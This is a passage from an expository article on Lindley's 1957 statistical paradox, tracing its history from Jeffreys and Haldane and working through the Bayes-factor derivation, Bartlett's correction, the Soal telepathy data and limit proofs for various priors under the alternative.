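# Lindley's 1957 paradox and the role of prior mass on the null value

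## Significance tests, posterior probabilities and priors with mass on a point

Lindley's paradox, also called the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, occurs when a significance test gives grounds for rejecting a hypothesis but Bayes's theorem, applied to the same data, makes that hypothesis very probable. The best-known example comes from the British statistician Dennis Lindley, who showed in *A Statistical Paradox* (1957) that a result can be significant at the 5% level while the hypothesis being tested has a posterior probability of 95%. Shafer (1982) credits Lindley with first calling the disagreement a paradox, but the disagreement was about twenty years older.

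In an early case from the 1930s, Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist who also worked on probability, considered measurements of the node of Venus, a point where the planet's orbit crosses a reference plane. The node seemed to move slightly more than it should, and a genuine excess would have contradicted Einstein's law of gravitation. The estimate drew on 12,319 observations and lay 3.5 standard errors from zero. If the true excess is zero, chance produces a deviation that large about four times in 10,000, so by the usual rule the anomaly was real. Under Jeffreys's own test, however, the observations were about six times as probable if there was no excess as if there was a real one, as Wagenmakers and Ly (2021) recount in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*.

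The astronomer Arthur Eddington also did not believe in the excess, but for a different reason. It was one of fifteen such quantities, and the chance that one of fifteen would deviate that far is 0.006. Jeffreys wrote to Ronald Fisher, who had done most to spread significance testing, and asked whether any statistician had ever attributed such a deviation to chance. Fisher was inclined to trust Eddington on the astronomy, but thought 0.006 was ordinarily small enough to claim significance.

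### The p-value

A made-up example with rounder numbers shows what each side calculates. Suppose a drug changes blood pressure by θ millimetres of mercury (mm) on average. The null hypothesis, H0, is that θ equals the null value θ0, which here is 0. The alternative, H1, is that θ has some other value. Individual patients' changes vary around θ with a known standard deviation σ of 10 mm. In a trial with n = 100 patients, the average change is 1.96 mm.

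An average of many patients varies less from trial to trial than a single patient does. Its spread is the standard error, s = σ/√n, which here is 10/√100 = 1 mm. Dividing the distance between the sample mean and θ0 by the standard error gives z:

z = (sample mean − θ0) / s = (1.96 − 0) / 1 = 1.96

The p-value is the probability, if H0 is true, of a z at least this far from zero in either direction, so z = 1.96 gives p = 0.05. A researcher using significance level α rejects H0 when p is no larger than α. The customary α is 5%, so the drug trial is just significant. Fisher's stated reason for choosing 5% was convenience, since the corresponding deviation is 1.96, or nearly 2.

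The sample size enters this calculation only through the standard error. With a million patients, s would be 0.01 mm, and an average change of 0.0196 mm would give the same z and p-value as a change of 1.96 mm with a hundred patients. The p-value also does not involve any specific alternative to θ0. It measures how unusual the data would be under H0, not the probability that H0 is true.

### Likelihood and the Bayes factor

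To get a probability for H0 one needs Bayes's theorem, which starts from a prior probability, held before the data come in, and turns it into a posterior probability. The data enter through the likelihood. The likelihood of a value of θ is the probability (for continuous measurements, the probability density) of the observed data if θ has that value. In the drug trial it is proportional to

exp[−(1.96 − θ)² / 2s²]

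which equals 1 at θ = 1.96, where the fit is perfect, 0.147 at θ = 0 and 0.0098 at θ = 5.

Suppose first that earlier work has left only two possibilities: the drug does nothing, or it changes blood pressure by exactly 5 mm. The Bayes factor BF01 is the likelihood of H0 divided by that of H1, here 0.147/0.0098, or about 15. Bayes's theorem then takes a simple form:

posterior odds on H0 = BF01 × prior odds on H0

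If the two hypotheses were equally probable beforehand, the odds on H0 rise from 1:1 to 15:1, and its probability rises from 50% to 94%. The trial is therefore strong evidence for the null hypothesis even though it is significant at 5%, because 1.96 is considerably closer to 0 than to 5. A result with a p-value of 0.05 is unlikely under H0, but this one is much less likely under the only alternative.

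Most alternatives are less definite than "exactly 5". When H1 allows many values of θ, its likelihood is the average of their likelihoods, weighted by their prior probabilities under H1. Values far from the observed mean lower the average. Breadth therefore lowers the likelihood of a hypothesis that covers everything from a large fall to a large rise, even if that hypothesis includes the value that fits best.

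### Why an exact value needs its own probability

This is difficult to apply to the hypothesis θ = 0 when the prior is a density, because a density gives every single value a probability of zero. Someone who knows little about the drug might spread the prior probability evenly from −10 to +10 mm. The density is then 0.05 per millimetre, and the probability of an interval is the area under the curve. The interval from −0.5 to 0.5 mm has a probability of 5%, and the interval from −0.005 to 0.005 mm has 0.05%. As the interval narrows around θ = 0, its probability approaches zero, so the value θ = 0 itself has none. This is true even of a density with a sharp peak at zero.

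If the prior probability that θ is exactly 0 is zero, the posterior probability is zero too, because Bayes's theorem only multiplies the prior by a finite factor. This would hold even if a billion patients had an average change of 0.000 mm. The posterior density would concentrate near 0, which may well be all that a doctor wants to know, but we couldn't use it to judge whether H0 is true.

Anyone who wants a posterior probability for H0 must therefore give it some prior probability directly. The device for this is a mixed prior. It places a positive probability c, a point mass, on θ0 and spreads the remaining 1 − c over other values with a density f:

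prior = c × (point mass at θ0) + (1 − c) × f(θ)

Lovric (2025), in *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is*, writes Lindley's prior in this form and traces the paradox to the first term, which assigns positive probability to a single point even though a point has no length.

In the drug trial, setting c = ½ and spreading the other half of the probability evenly from −10 to +10 gives 50% to a change of exactly zero and 2.5% to all other values between −0.5 and 0.5 combined. This prior is far from ignorance about θ, and it makes sense only for someone who takes seriously the possibility that the drug has no effect at all.

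The area under the likelihood curve is √(2π) × s, or about 2.51. Dividing it by the 20 mm range now gives an average likelihood under H1 of 0.125. The likelihood of H0 is still 0.147, so BF01 is 1.17. A result that is just significant at 5% has therefore raised the probability of the null hypothesis from 50% to 54%. Reaching Lindley's 95% takes many more observations.

### Where the mixed prior came from

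The idea of putting prior mass on a point began as an answer to a problem about scientific laws. In 1918 the philosopher C. D. Broad examined a rule, going back to Laplace, that treats every possible number of things with a given property in a population of n, from 0 to n, as equally probable. If a sample of m things all have the property, the probability that the whole population has it is (m + 1)/(n + 1). For example, if someone inspects a thousand apple trees out of a million and every one bears apples, the probability that all million do is about one in a thousand. Under this rule, a general law could become probable only after someone had checked nearly every instance. Jeffreys later called this result preposterous.

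Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch took up the problem in three papers between 1919 and 1923. In the first, Wrinch and Jeffreys, in *On Some Aspects of the Theory of Probability*, considered a number x that might with equal probability be any whole number. The probability that x is 1053, they argued, must be smaller than any finite number. They did not want to call it zero, since that would put a perfectly possible value on a level with an impossible one, and settled on an infinitesimal. (The modern theory of densities uses zero and accepts that events of probability zero can happen.)

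Broad's difficulty arises because Laplace's rule treats the law "all n" as one of n + 1 equally probable possibilities, so the law's prior probability is tiny when n is large. To avoid this, Wrinch and Jeffreys proposed in 1921 that a law should have a finite prior probability that does not depend on the size of the population. If the law about the apple trees starts with probability ½ and the other half is spread evenly over the remaining counts, the same thousand trees raise its probability to about 0.999. Their 1921 paper also introduced the odds form of Bayes's theorem.

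Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, trace the use of a point mass together with a density in a statistical test to a 1932 paper by the biologist Haldane. His example was the primrose *Primula sinensis*, which has twelve pairs of chromosomes of roughly equal size. Two genes picked at random lie on different chromosomes in 11 cases out of 12, and then the proportion of offspring that show a new combination of the two traits ("cross-overs") is exactly 0.5. In the remaining case, the genes share a chromosome and the proportion can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Haldane therefore put a prior mass of 11/12 on 0.5 and spread the other 1/12 evenly between 0 and 0.5.

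Haldane then supposed a family of 400 seedlings with 160 cross-overs, compared with the 200 expected if the proportion were 0.5. The probability that the genes lie on different chromosomes falls from 0.917 to 0.028. The odds change from 11 to 1 in favour to about 35 to 1 against, because the data are about 386 times as probable under the alternative. A significance test also rejects a proportion of 0.5, since the count is four standard errors below 200 and p is about 0.00006. Strong enough evidence can thus make the null value improbable even under a mixed prior, and the two methods often agree.

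Another result in Haldane's paper comes closer to Lindley's. Suppose that a property may be entirely absent from a population, and give its absence a prior probability k. If n observations turn up no instance, and the rest of the prior is uniform, the probability of absence becomes (n + 1)k/(nk + 1). With k at 1% and 10,000 observations, this is 99%, and it tends to 1 as n grows, however small k is. Haldane's data fit the null value perfectly, whereas in Lindley's case the posterior probability tends to 1 even though the sample mean remains significantly different from θ0.

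The extent of Haldane's influence on Jeffreys is hard to establish. Both were in Cambridge until 1932 and knew each other well, and Jeffreys published a comment on Haldane's paper. In a footnote in *Theory of Probability* (1939), Jeffreys wrote that the paper contained the concentration of prior probability that became the basis of his own tests. He did not mention Haldane when he published the first of those tests. Etz and Wagenmakers suspect a direct influence but found no surviving letters between the two men from those years.

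Jeffreys published that first set of tests in *Some Tests of Significance, Treated by the Theory of Probability* (1935). One of them tests whether two populations contain the same proportion of members with some property. Jeffreys gave "no difference" a probability of ½, reasoning that someone who is asked a question and told nothing else should treat the possible answers as equally probable. He gave the other ½ to a difference, with the two proportions independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

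### What Jeffreys had already seen

These tests conflicted with significance testing from the start. In his 1935 paper, Jeffreys stated that no fixed multiple of the standard error can serve as the threshold for significance, because the multiple required grows with the number of observations. In 1938 he wrote that, as a result, people who habitually used the 5% rule with large samples would sometimes announce a new effect when the evidence counted against one.

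Lindley acknowledged that Jeffreys had priority, citing the appendix to the 1948 edition of *Theory of Probability*, but added that Jeffreys wanted to bring out the similarity to Fisher's tests and did not emphasise the discrepancies. Wagenmakers and Ly reply that this "requires revision", and quote Jeffreys on the subject from sixteen articles and two books published between 1935 and 1957. Their quotations settle the theoretical point, since they show that Jeffreys repeatedly explained why a fixed multiple of the standard error could not be right.

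Lindley's remark still fairly describes the appendix he cited, where Jeffreys says that opposite decisions will be very rare. In 1937 Jeffreys reported having met only one case where the choice of test would change the decision, the node of Venus. Lovric thinks that Jeffreys underestimated the problem, since data sets now run to millions of observations. Larger samples make the conflict possible in many more studies, but they don't necessarily make it common. If H0 is exactly true, |z| exceeds 1.96 in 5% of studies at any sample size. If θ differs from θ0 by a fixed amount, |z| keeps growing with n and the two methods eventually agree that H0 is false. So "rare" is roughly right for a single test, but if a genetic study tests a million variants with no effect, about 50,000 of them will be significant at the 5% level.

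### The two questions

Lindley made two claims about the prior that produces the paradox. One is that, as n grows without limit, the paradox arises with almost any prior that has a concentration on the null value θ0 and none elsewhere. At a given sample size, the rest of the prior does matter. In the node of Venus example, the estimate is 3.5 standard errors from zero, and the Bayes factor of 6 in favour of a zero excess requires an alternative spread evenly over a range nearly 7,000 standard errors wide. Over a range a tenth as wide, the Bayes factor would be 0.6, and the same observations would count mildly against a zero excess. The first question is how much the rest of the prior can vary with the paradox still arising as n grows.

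Lindley also claims that the paradox requires prior probability concentrated on the null value. Most later writers have accepted this, including many who dislike the paradox and hope to escape it by refusing to put probability on a single point. Wagenmakers and Ly disagree. They replace the point mass with a narrow continuous peak around θ0, which gives the exact null value probability zero, and argue that the conflict remains.

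## Lindley's 1957 calculation

Lindley's example has the same structure as the drug trial. There are n normally distributed observations with known standard deviation σ, and a mixed prior spreads the probability 1 − c evenly over an interval of length I containing θ0. The sample mean is just significant, and the problem is to find the posterior probability of H0 and how it depends on n.

### The derivation

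Given a sample mean x̄, the likelihood of a value θ is proportional to

exp[−n(x̄ − θ)² / 2σ²]

This is a bell-shaped curve that peaks at θ = x̄, where its height is 1, and it gets narrower as n grows. The posterior probability of each hypothesis is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by its likelihood. For H0 this product is

c × exp[−n(x̄ − θ0)² / 2σ²]

As in the drug trial, the likelihood of H1 is the area under the curve inside the interval, divided by I. Lindley assumes that x̄ lies well inside the interval, so that nearly all of the curve does too. The whole area is σ√(2π/n), so the product for H1 is

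(1 − c) × σ√(2π/n) / I

Now suppose that the result is significant at exactly the level α. The sample mean is then z standard errors from θ0, so x̄ = θ0 + zσ/√n, with z = 1.96 for the 5% level. When we put this into the product for H0, both n and σ cancel, and what remains is c × exp(−z²/2). Dividing the product for H0 by the sum of the two products gives the posterior probability:

P(H0 | data) = c exp(−z²/2) / [c exp(−z²/2) + (1 − c)(σ/I)√(2π/n)]

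The same result is easier to read as odds:

posterior odds on H0 = [c/(1 − c)] × (I/σ) × √(n/2π) × exp(−z²/2)

With z and the prior fixed, the odds grow in proportion to √n, so four times as many observations double them. As n increases without limit, the posterior probability of H0 tends to 1, however small c is. So for any c above zero and any α, there is a sample size at which the result is just significant at level α and H0 has a posterior probability of 1 − α, which Lindley called the strong contrast.

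The growing n describes a series of separate experiments, each larger than the last and each just significant, rather than a single experiment that keeps collecting data. Since the standard error shrinks as n grows, the sample mean has to be closer to θ0 in each new experiment to stay 1.96 standard errors away. For large enough n, x̄ is therefore well inside the interval, as the calculation assumes.

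The drug trial shows where the √n comes from. With 100 patients, values of θ within two standard errors of the sample mean cover 4 mm of the 20 mm range, or 20% of the alternative. With 26,400 patients, they cover only 0.25 mm, or 1.2%. The null value fits as well as before, because it is still 1.96 standard errors away, but a much larger part of H1 now fits the data badly. Jeffreys explained the effect this way in 1936, in a passage that Wagenmakers and Ly quote. He argued that an estimate about the size of the standard error is what one would expect if there is no real difference, whereas a real difference that could lie anywhere in a long range would lie in the short stretch near zero only by a remarkable coincidence.

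Lindley first stated the conflict more sharply, using confidence intervals. A 95% confidence interval consists of the values that a 5% test would not reject, so here it barely excludes θ0. One could then be 95% confident that θ differs from θ0 while believing with 95% probability that it equals θ0. Later in the article he withdrew this version. He argued that confidence limits are meant to describe θ for someone who starts out knowing nothing about it, unlike a person with a point mass on θ0. He still maintained that there was a conflict with the significance level itself.

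### Bartlett's correction

Lindley's printed formula lacks the factor 1/I. A probability of 1 − c spread evenly over an interval of length I has a density of (1 − c)/I, but he used 1 − c. The statistician M. S. Bartlett pointed out the slip in a comment later in 1957 and added that the corrected expression agreed with one in Jeffreys's book. Jeffreys had published it by 1936, using m for the length of the range.

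Without the factor, the answer depends on the unit of measurement. In the drug trial, with σ = 10 mm and n = 100, the uncorrected formula gives H0 a posterior probability of 5.5% if c is ½. If the same blood pressures are recorded in centimetres, so that σ = 1, the probability becomes 37%. In the corrected formula, I and σ appear only as the ratio I/σ, which is 2 in either unit, so the probability is 54% both times. This agrees with the Bayes factor of 1.17 found earlier.

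*The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) calls Bartlett's correction crucial. In an editorial note after Bartlett's comment, Maurice Kendall reported that Lindley agreed and apologised, but added that the slip affected neither the general argument nor the examples. These assessments are compatible. The limiting claim holds for any fixed I, because a constant factor cannot stop √n from growing. The sample size at which the strong contrast appears does depend on I, since doubling I/σ cuts the required n to a quarter. Bartlett also noticed that an infinite I makes H0 certain whatever the data, which is a separate problem about ever wider priors.

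Kendall was right about the examples because they use an interval of length 1, for which the missing factor equals 1. This length is natural in the telepathy example below, where θ is a proportion between 0 and 1. In the main numerical example, Lindley sets σ = 1 and does not mention the interval's length, but his figures match the corrected formula only if I = 1. The alternative therefore covers a range just one standard deviation wide. In the drug trial, that would be a range of 10 mm, such as −5 to +5.

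### The numerical example

With c = ½, z = 1.96 and σ = I = 1, the prior odds are 1 and the formula reduces to

posterior odds on H0 = √(n/2π) × exp(−1.96²/2) ≈ 0.0584 × √n

The table below gives some of Lindley's posterior probabilities, with the odds and the distance of the sample mean from θ0. The p-value is 0.05 in every row.

| Observations (n) | Distance of x̄ from θ0 | Posterior odds on H0 | Posterior probability of H0 |
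|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.620 | 0.18 | 0.156 |
| 100 | 0.196 | 0.58 | 0.369 |
| 300 | 0.113 | 1.01 | 0.503 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 1.85 | 0.649 |
| 10,000 | 0.0196 | 5.84 | 0.854 |
| 100,000 | 0.0062 | 18.5 | 0.949 |

With about 300 observations, a result significant at 5% leaves the probability of H0 unchanged, and in larger samples it raises that probability. Lindley concluded that a significance level cannot measure doubt about the null hypothesis. He argued that a measure of belief should keep its meaning, just as a yard stays the same length from one day to the next. The 5% level does not keep its meaning, since it corresponds to a posterior probability of H0 of 37% in one experiment and 85% in another.

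He also used the table to explain why significance tests had worked well in practice. The posterior probability of H0 rises so slowly with sample size that a significant result still gave some reason to doubt H0 in the small and medium samples most researchers had. He thought the reason could be very strong in samples of fewer than ten.

That last part rests on entries that can't be right. Lindley's table gives H0 a posterior probability of 0.055 for one observation and 0.116 for five. But the likelihood of H0 is 0.147, and the likelihood of H1 is an average of values that never exceed 1. So BF01 is at least 0.147, and with c = ½ the posterior probability of H0 is at least 0.128, whatever the prior under H1.

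The error comes from assuming that x̄ is well inside the interval. With very few observations, the likelihood curve is wider than an interval of length 1, and the formula counts area outside it. If the interval is centred on θ0, even x̄ lies outside until n reaches 16. For a centred interval, the exact posterior probability is 0.34 at n = 10, not 0.156, and it is at least 0.29 at every sample size. The formula is accurate from about 100 observations onwards, so the approximation does not undermine the paradox, but it makes significant results from small samples look much stronger than they are.

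### The sample size for the strong contrast

Lindley wrote that it would take about 10,000 observations to reach the strong contrast, but his table gives H0 a probability of only 0.854 at that sample size. The strong contrast requires a probability of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, and 0.0584 × √n equals 19 when n is about 105,700. Lindley's figure of 10,000 is most likely missing a zero, since the table gives 0.949 at 100,000.

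Lovric calculated the sample size from Lindley's formula for several significance levels, again with c = ½, and found 105,685 for the 5% level. (The small difference arises from rounding z to 1.96.) The sample size is about 3.4 million for the 2% level and 46.9 million for the 1% level. It rises steeply because a stricter level makes the contrast harder to reach in two ways. Going from 5% to 1% raises the odds required on H0 from 19 to 99. It also moves the sample mean further from θ0, which lowers the likelihood of H0 from 0.147 to 0.036. Together these changes require √n to be 21 times as large, so n must be more than 440 times as large.

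A second column in Lovric's table uses a normal prior under H1 with standard deviation σ. With this prior, only 16,816 observations are needed at the 5% level. The entry for the 1% level is 2,195,961 but should be about 7.46 million. The formula beside the table is the Bayes factor for H1 over H0, but it is labelled as H0 over H1.

Each of these numbers depends on how wide the alternative is compared with σ, so none is a general threshold. In the drug trial, where the range is two standard deviations wide, the number for the 5% level is about 26,400 patients, a quarter of 105,700. The average change in blood pressure would then be 0.12 mm. A doctor might well regard such a change as no effect, but it would still be statistically significant, and the posterior probability that the effect is exactly zero would be 95%.

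### The telepathy experiments

Lindley applied his calculation to telepathy experiments by Samuel Soal and Frederick Bateman, who published them as a book in 1954. Soal, a mathematics lecturer in London, asked people to guess which of five cards another person was looking at. Someone without telepathic powers should be right one time in five, so θ0 = 0.2 and the variance of a single guess is σ² = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The posterior probability depends on n/σ², so a given number of observations in the main example corresponds to 0.16 times as many guesses.

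The 300 observations that leave the probability of H0 unchanged therefore correspond to 48 guesses. A result just significant at 5% after 48 guesses means about 15 hits, where chance would produce 9 or 10. Someone who began with an open mind about telepathy should still have an open mind after seeing that result. Lindley added that a just significant result in 1,600 trials would raise the belief that telepathy did not exist to 95%. This figure is 0.16 × 10,000, so it repeats his earlier slip. After 1,600 trials the probability is 85%, and it takes about 16,900 to reach 95%. A just significant result in 16,900 trials would be about 3,482 hits, or 20.6%.

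Lindley had called 1,600 a moderate number compared with the 37,100 trials that one of Soal's subjects, Gloria Stewart, had completed. Even the corrected number is less than half of that, so the strong contrast was within reach of a real experiment. But it did not arise there, because Stewart's results were far beyond the edge of significance. Her 9,410 hits were 1,990 more than chance would lead one to expect, a difference of almost 26 standard errors. With c = ½, Lindley found that the posterior probability of H0 was of the order of 10⁻¹⁴⁰, and he described the evidence for her telepathic powers as "rather strong". (The normal approximation is poor this far from the mean, and exact binomial probabilities give about 10⁻¹³⁴. The difference has no practical importance.)

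At the time, these data seemed unusually respectable. According to *Dr Soal*, the Society for Psychical Research's announcement of a later study of the case, Soal seemed a cautious investigator who doubted spiritualist beliefs. His colleagues did not know that he was falsifying his results.

Betty Markwick, a statistician, published the decisive evidence in 1978, three years after Soal's death. According to the Psi Encyclopedia's *Samuel George Soal*, she found repeated sequences of up to 25 target digits in the records of another subject, Basil Shackleton. Some repeats contained extra digits, which almost always matched Shackleton's guesses. Soal had apparently left gaps or easily changed digits, then altered the targets once he knew the guesses.

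Markwick later examined the Stewart records with Donald West, a researcher at the Society for Psychical Research, and they published their findings in 2018. Most of the surviving score sheets were copies Soal had made in the 1950s, some with crude imitations of the witnesses' signatures. Bateman saw one of them and said that his signature was forged. On the few original sheets, Markwick noticed that some digits that produced hits differed from their neighbours in ink or alignment. The Psi Encyclopedia concludes that none of Soal's experiments with Stewart can be trusted.

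Lindley's arithmetic is still correct. H0 was the hypothesis that the guesses succeeded one time in five, and the records rule that out. The mistake is to infer from "θ is not 0.2" that Mrs Stewart is telepathic, because H1 covers every reason why the recorded rate might differ from 0.2. Suppose someone gives fraud a prior probability of one in a thousand and telepathy one in a million, and that both would make a hit rate of about 25% equally likely. The data eliminate chance but don't change the ratio between the other two, so fraud is still a thousand times as probable as telepathy. A very small posterior probability for the null value is evidence for a particular explanation only to the extent that H1 includes no more probable one.

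### Barnard's reading and the height of the curve

The statistician George Barnard suggested to Lindley that one could see the conflict without any prior probabilities. His suggestion concerns the sampling distribution of the mean, that is, how probable different sample means are if H0 is true. This is a bell-shaped curve around θ0 with a total area of 1. As n grows it becomes narrower, so it has to become taller. At a distance of z standard errors from the centre, its height is

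√n × exp(−z²/2) / (σ√(2π))

With z fixed, this height increases without limit as n grows, but the p-value, which is the area under the curve's two tails beyond the observed mean and its mirror image, stays at 5%.

Lindley concluded that the paradox arises because a significance test uses an area under the curve, whereas the Bayesian argument uses the curve's height (the "ordinate") at the observed value. He directed this against Fisher, who had argued that a significant result means either that something rare has happened or that the null hypothesis is false. Lindley replied that the rare event is the whole set of results at least as extreme as the observed one, and the probability of the observed result itself behaves quite differently.

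This diagnosis is correct, but the height by itself is not evidence for H0. The height is a density, so its value depends on the unit of measurement. It also grows with the sample size under every other hypothesis that puts θ a fixed number of standard errors from the sample mean. If θ equals the sample mean, the height at the observed value is 6.8 times as great as under H0, at any sample size. As Wagenmakers and Ly note, the paradox disappears if one judges H1 only by its best-fitting value. Lindley himself remarked that Barnard's version omits alternative hypotheses, which seemed to him basic to any approach.

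In the drug trial, the sample mean under H1 could fall almost anywhere in the 20 mm range, and its density is 0.05 per millimetre whether the trial has 100 patients or 26,400. Under H0, the density at the just significant value is 0.058 per millimetre with 100 patients and 0.95 with 26,400. The Bayes factor is the density under H0 divided by the density under H1, so it rises from 1.17 to 19. The higher density under H0 becomes evidence for H0 because the density under H1 stays the same, which depends on how probability is spread over the alternative values. Barnard's reading therefore still needs a distribution over those values, although it doesn't need the prior probability c.

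One can avoid even that distribution by naming a single rival in advance. Wagenmakers and Ly describe such an argument by the statistician Jack Good, who wanted to persuade a naive student without using Bayesian methods. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and the student chooses a 57% probability of heads as the rival. If 16,700 tosses produce 8,517 heads, or 51%, the p-value is just below 0.01. But 51% is much closer to 50% than to 57%, and the data are about 10⁵¹ times as probable if the coin is fair as if the student's rival is true. A large enough sample will have this effect for any rival fixed beforehand, but not for one chosen afterwards to fit the data, such as 51%. Good's argument therefore shows that data with a small p-value can favour the null over a particular alternative, but not over every alternative.

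Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson defend tail areas differently, with a theory of testing that does include alternatives. Before seeing the data, they choose which results will lead to rejection, so that the test rejects a true null hypothesis in only 5% of cases and a false one as often as possible. Lindley accepted that this gives the tails a purpose, but objected that the theory does not justify keeping the level at 5% for every sample size. Pearson had already accepted, in a 1953 comment on an earlier article by Lindley, that it was quite legitimate to lower the level as the sample grows.

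Lindley's other objection is that, after the experiment, we know the result fell exactly on the edge of the rejection region, not just somewhere in it. In the trial with 26,400 patients, this extra information reverses which hypothesis the evidence favours. The chance of a significant result is 5% under H0 and almost 99% under H1, because only a sample mean within 0.12 mm of zero would fail to be significant. Learning only that the result was significant therefore gives a Bayes factor of about 20 in favour of H1. But learning that z was exactly 1.96 gives a Bayes factor of 19 in favour of H0, because most of the significant results that H1 makes probable are much further from zero.

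## Why almost any distribution over the other values gives the same limit

Lindley's calculation spreads the alternative's prior probability evenly over an interval, but he wrote that the phenomenon "would persist with almost any prior probability distribution" that has a concentration on the null value and none elsewhere. If the rest of the prior follows a bounded density, the posterior probability of H0 still tends to 1 when z is fixed and n grows. The same holds for a density that rises to infinity at θ0, provided it doesn't rise too rapidly. Lindley did not say how rapid a rise is allowed, and instead of giving a proof, he mentioned that a steepest-descent argument would work.

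For normally distributed observations, the result holds even if the prior has concentrations at other values or a steep density. These affect only how quickly the posterior probability of H0 approaches 1.

### Bounded densities

Steepest descent is a method for approximating an integral when nearly all of it comes from a narrow peak. The integral here is the average likelihood under H1,

average likelihood = ∫ exp[−n(x̄ − θ)² / 2σ²] f(θ) dθ

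where f is the density of θ if H1 is true. The exponential is close to zero except within a few standard errors of the sample mean. As n grows, this window gets narrower, and it also closes in on θ0, because x̄ is only z standard errors away. If f is continuous and positive at θ0, it hardly varies inside such a narrow window, so we can replace f(θ) by the constant f(θ0) and move it outside the integral. What remains is the area under the likelihood curve, σ√(2π/n). The likelihood of H0 is exp(−z²/2), as before, so

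BF01 ≈ √n × exp(−z²/2) / [f(θ0) × σ√(2π)]

With a uniform density, f(θ0) is 1/I, which gives the formula from Lindley's example. For any other continuous density, only its height at the null value matters in a large enough sample. In the drug trial, the uniform alternative from −10 to +10 mm has a height of 0.05 per millimetre, and a normal alternative with a standard deviation of 5 mm has a height of 0.08 at zero. With 26,400 patients and z = 1.96, the Bayes factor in favour of H0 is 19 for the uniform alternative and 11.9 for the normal one. If z stays at 1.96 as the sample grows, both increase in proportion to √n.

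A bounded density is enough, even if it isn't continuous. If the density never exceeds M, the average likelihood is at most M times the area under the likelihood curve, and that area shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

### A proof for every fixed alternative

Lovric states the general claim without proving it: any proper prior that puts positive mass on the null value will behave in the same way. ("Proper" means that the probabilities add up to 1.) The proof is short. Take a value of θ at a distance d from θ0. Its likelihood is

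exp[−(z − d√n/σ)² / 2]

As n grows with z fixed, d√n/σ grows without limit for any nonzero d, so the likelihood tends to 0. The likelihood of θ0 stays at exp(−z²/2). Every other value of θ, however close to θ0, therefore eventually fits the data badly.

The average likelihood over the other values of θ tends to 0 by the dominated convergence theorem. A theorem is needed because at every sample size some values of θ, those near x̄, have a likelihood close to 1. Under the theorem, an average tends to the average of the limits if the quantities being averaged never exceed one fixed function with a finite average. The constant 1 is such a function here, because the likelihood never exceeds 1 and the average of 1 under a proper prior is 1.

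The same argument works without the theorem. Since H1 gives no probability to θ0 itself, for any ε > 0 there is a distance δ such that H1 gives a total probability of less than ε to the values within δ of θ0. These values contribute less than ε to the average likelihood, because no likelihood exceeds 1. Once δ√n/σ exceeds |z|, every value further away has a likelihood of at most exp[−(δ√n/σ − |z|)²/2], which tends to 0 as n grows. The average likelihood therefore eventually falls below 2ε. Since this holds for every ε, the average tends to 0 and the Bayes factor in favour of H0 grows without limit.

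The proof does not require the prior under H1 to have a density. The prior can include point masses, even infinitely many, as long as none is on θ0. Wagenmakers and Ly describe the result using three people. The first chooses any significance level above zero, and the second chooses any continuous prior under H1. Under regularity conditions, the third can then always construct data that lead the first to reject the null hypothesis and the second to accept it. For other statistical models, Lovric requires the likelihood to become concentrated in a region whose width shrinks like 1/√n, as it does in most standard models.

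For each fixed distribution under H1, some sample size produces the conflict, but no single sample size produces it for all of them. Whatever n is, a distribution under H1 could have nearly all its probability very close to the sample mean, and BF01 would then be about 0.147.

A concentration elsewhere can have this effect until the sample is large enough. Suppose that in the drug trial half of H1's probability is on a change of exactly 0.12 mm, perhaps because a rival theory predicts it, and the other half is uniform from −10 to +10. With 26,400 patients, a just significant average change is also 0.12 mm. The Bayes factor in favour of H0 is then 0.29 instead of 19, and the strong contrast disappears. With a million patients, a just significant change is 0.0196 mm, ten standard errors from the value that the rival theory predicts. The Bayes factor is then 234, compared with 117 without the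 concentration, because half of H1's probability is on a value that the data rule out. The likelihood of a fixed point falls exponentially with n, far faster than that of a spread-out alternative, which is also why Good's coin gave such a large ratio against 57%.

### How quickly the odds on H0 grow

The odds grow like √n when the density is finite and positive at θ0, but other densities give other rates. Suppose that near θ0 the density behaves like A|θ − θ0|^a, where A is a constant. When a is positive, the density falls to zero at θ0, and when a is negative, it rises to infinity. The exponent a must be greater than −1, or the area under the density near θ0 would be infinite.

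To find the rate, measure the distance from θ0 in standard errors by writing θ = θ0 + uσ/√n. The density contributes a factor (σ/√n)^a and the change of variable contributes another σ/√n, so

average likelihood ≈ A × (σ/√n)^(a+1) × ∫ |u|^a exp[−(u − z)²/2] du

The remaining integral doesn't involve n, so the odds on H0 grow like n^((a+1)/2). The table applies this to three densities on the range from −10 to +10 mm, all with z = 1.96 and c = ½.

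| Density under H1 | Growth of the odds on H0 | BF01, 100 patients | BF01, 10,000 patients | BF01, 1,000,000 patients | Patients needed for a 95% probability of H0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/√\|θ\| (a = −½) | n^(1/4) | 0.85 | 2.7 | 8.5 | 25.5 million |
| Uniform (a = 0) | n^(1/2) | 1.17 | 11.7 | 117 | 26,400 |
| Proportional to θ² (a = 2) | n^(3/2) | 8.0 | 8,050 | 8.05 million | 177 |

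The first density rises to infinity at the null value. Doubling the odds on H0 then takes sixteen times as many patients instead of four times as many, and the strong contrast appears in a trial with about as many patients as Australia has people, rather than in a large clinical trial. Someone who holds such a prior may never meet the paradox in practice.

The density in the last row is a non-local prior, meaning that it is zero at θ0. The statisticians Valen Johnson and David Rossell proposed this type of alternative in 2010 to reduce an imbalance in ordinary Bayesian tests, where evidence against a false null hypothesis accumulates exponentially with n but evidence for a true one accumulates only like √n. With a density that is zero at θ0, evidence for a true null accumulates faster. Such a density also concentrates H1 on effects that are clearly different from zero, which is arguably what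 a researcher means by an alternative.

Lovric mentions non-local priors among several proposals that do not resolve the paradox. These priors make it appear with far fewer patients. With 177 patients, an average change of 1.47 mm is just significant, but the probability that the drug does nothing is already 95%. This is partly because this particular density puts seven-eighths of its probability on changes of more than 5 mm. A non-local prior concentrated on smaller changes would need more patients to reach 95%, but the odds that the drug does nothing would still grow like n^(3/2).

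### Priors that are indifferent to the sample size

The rate n^((a+1)/2) slows as a approaches −1. At a = −1, the density would be proportional to 1/|θ − θ0| and the Bayes factor wouldn't depend on n.

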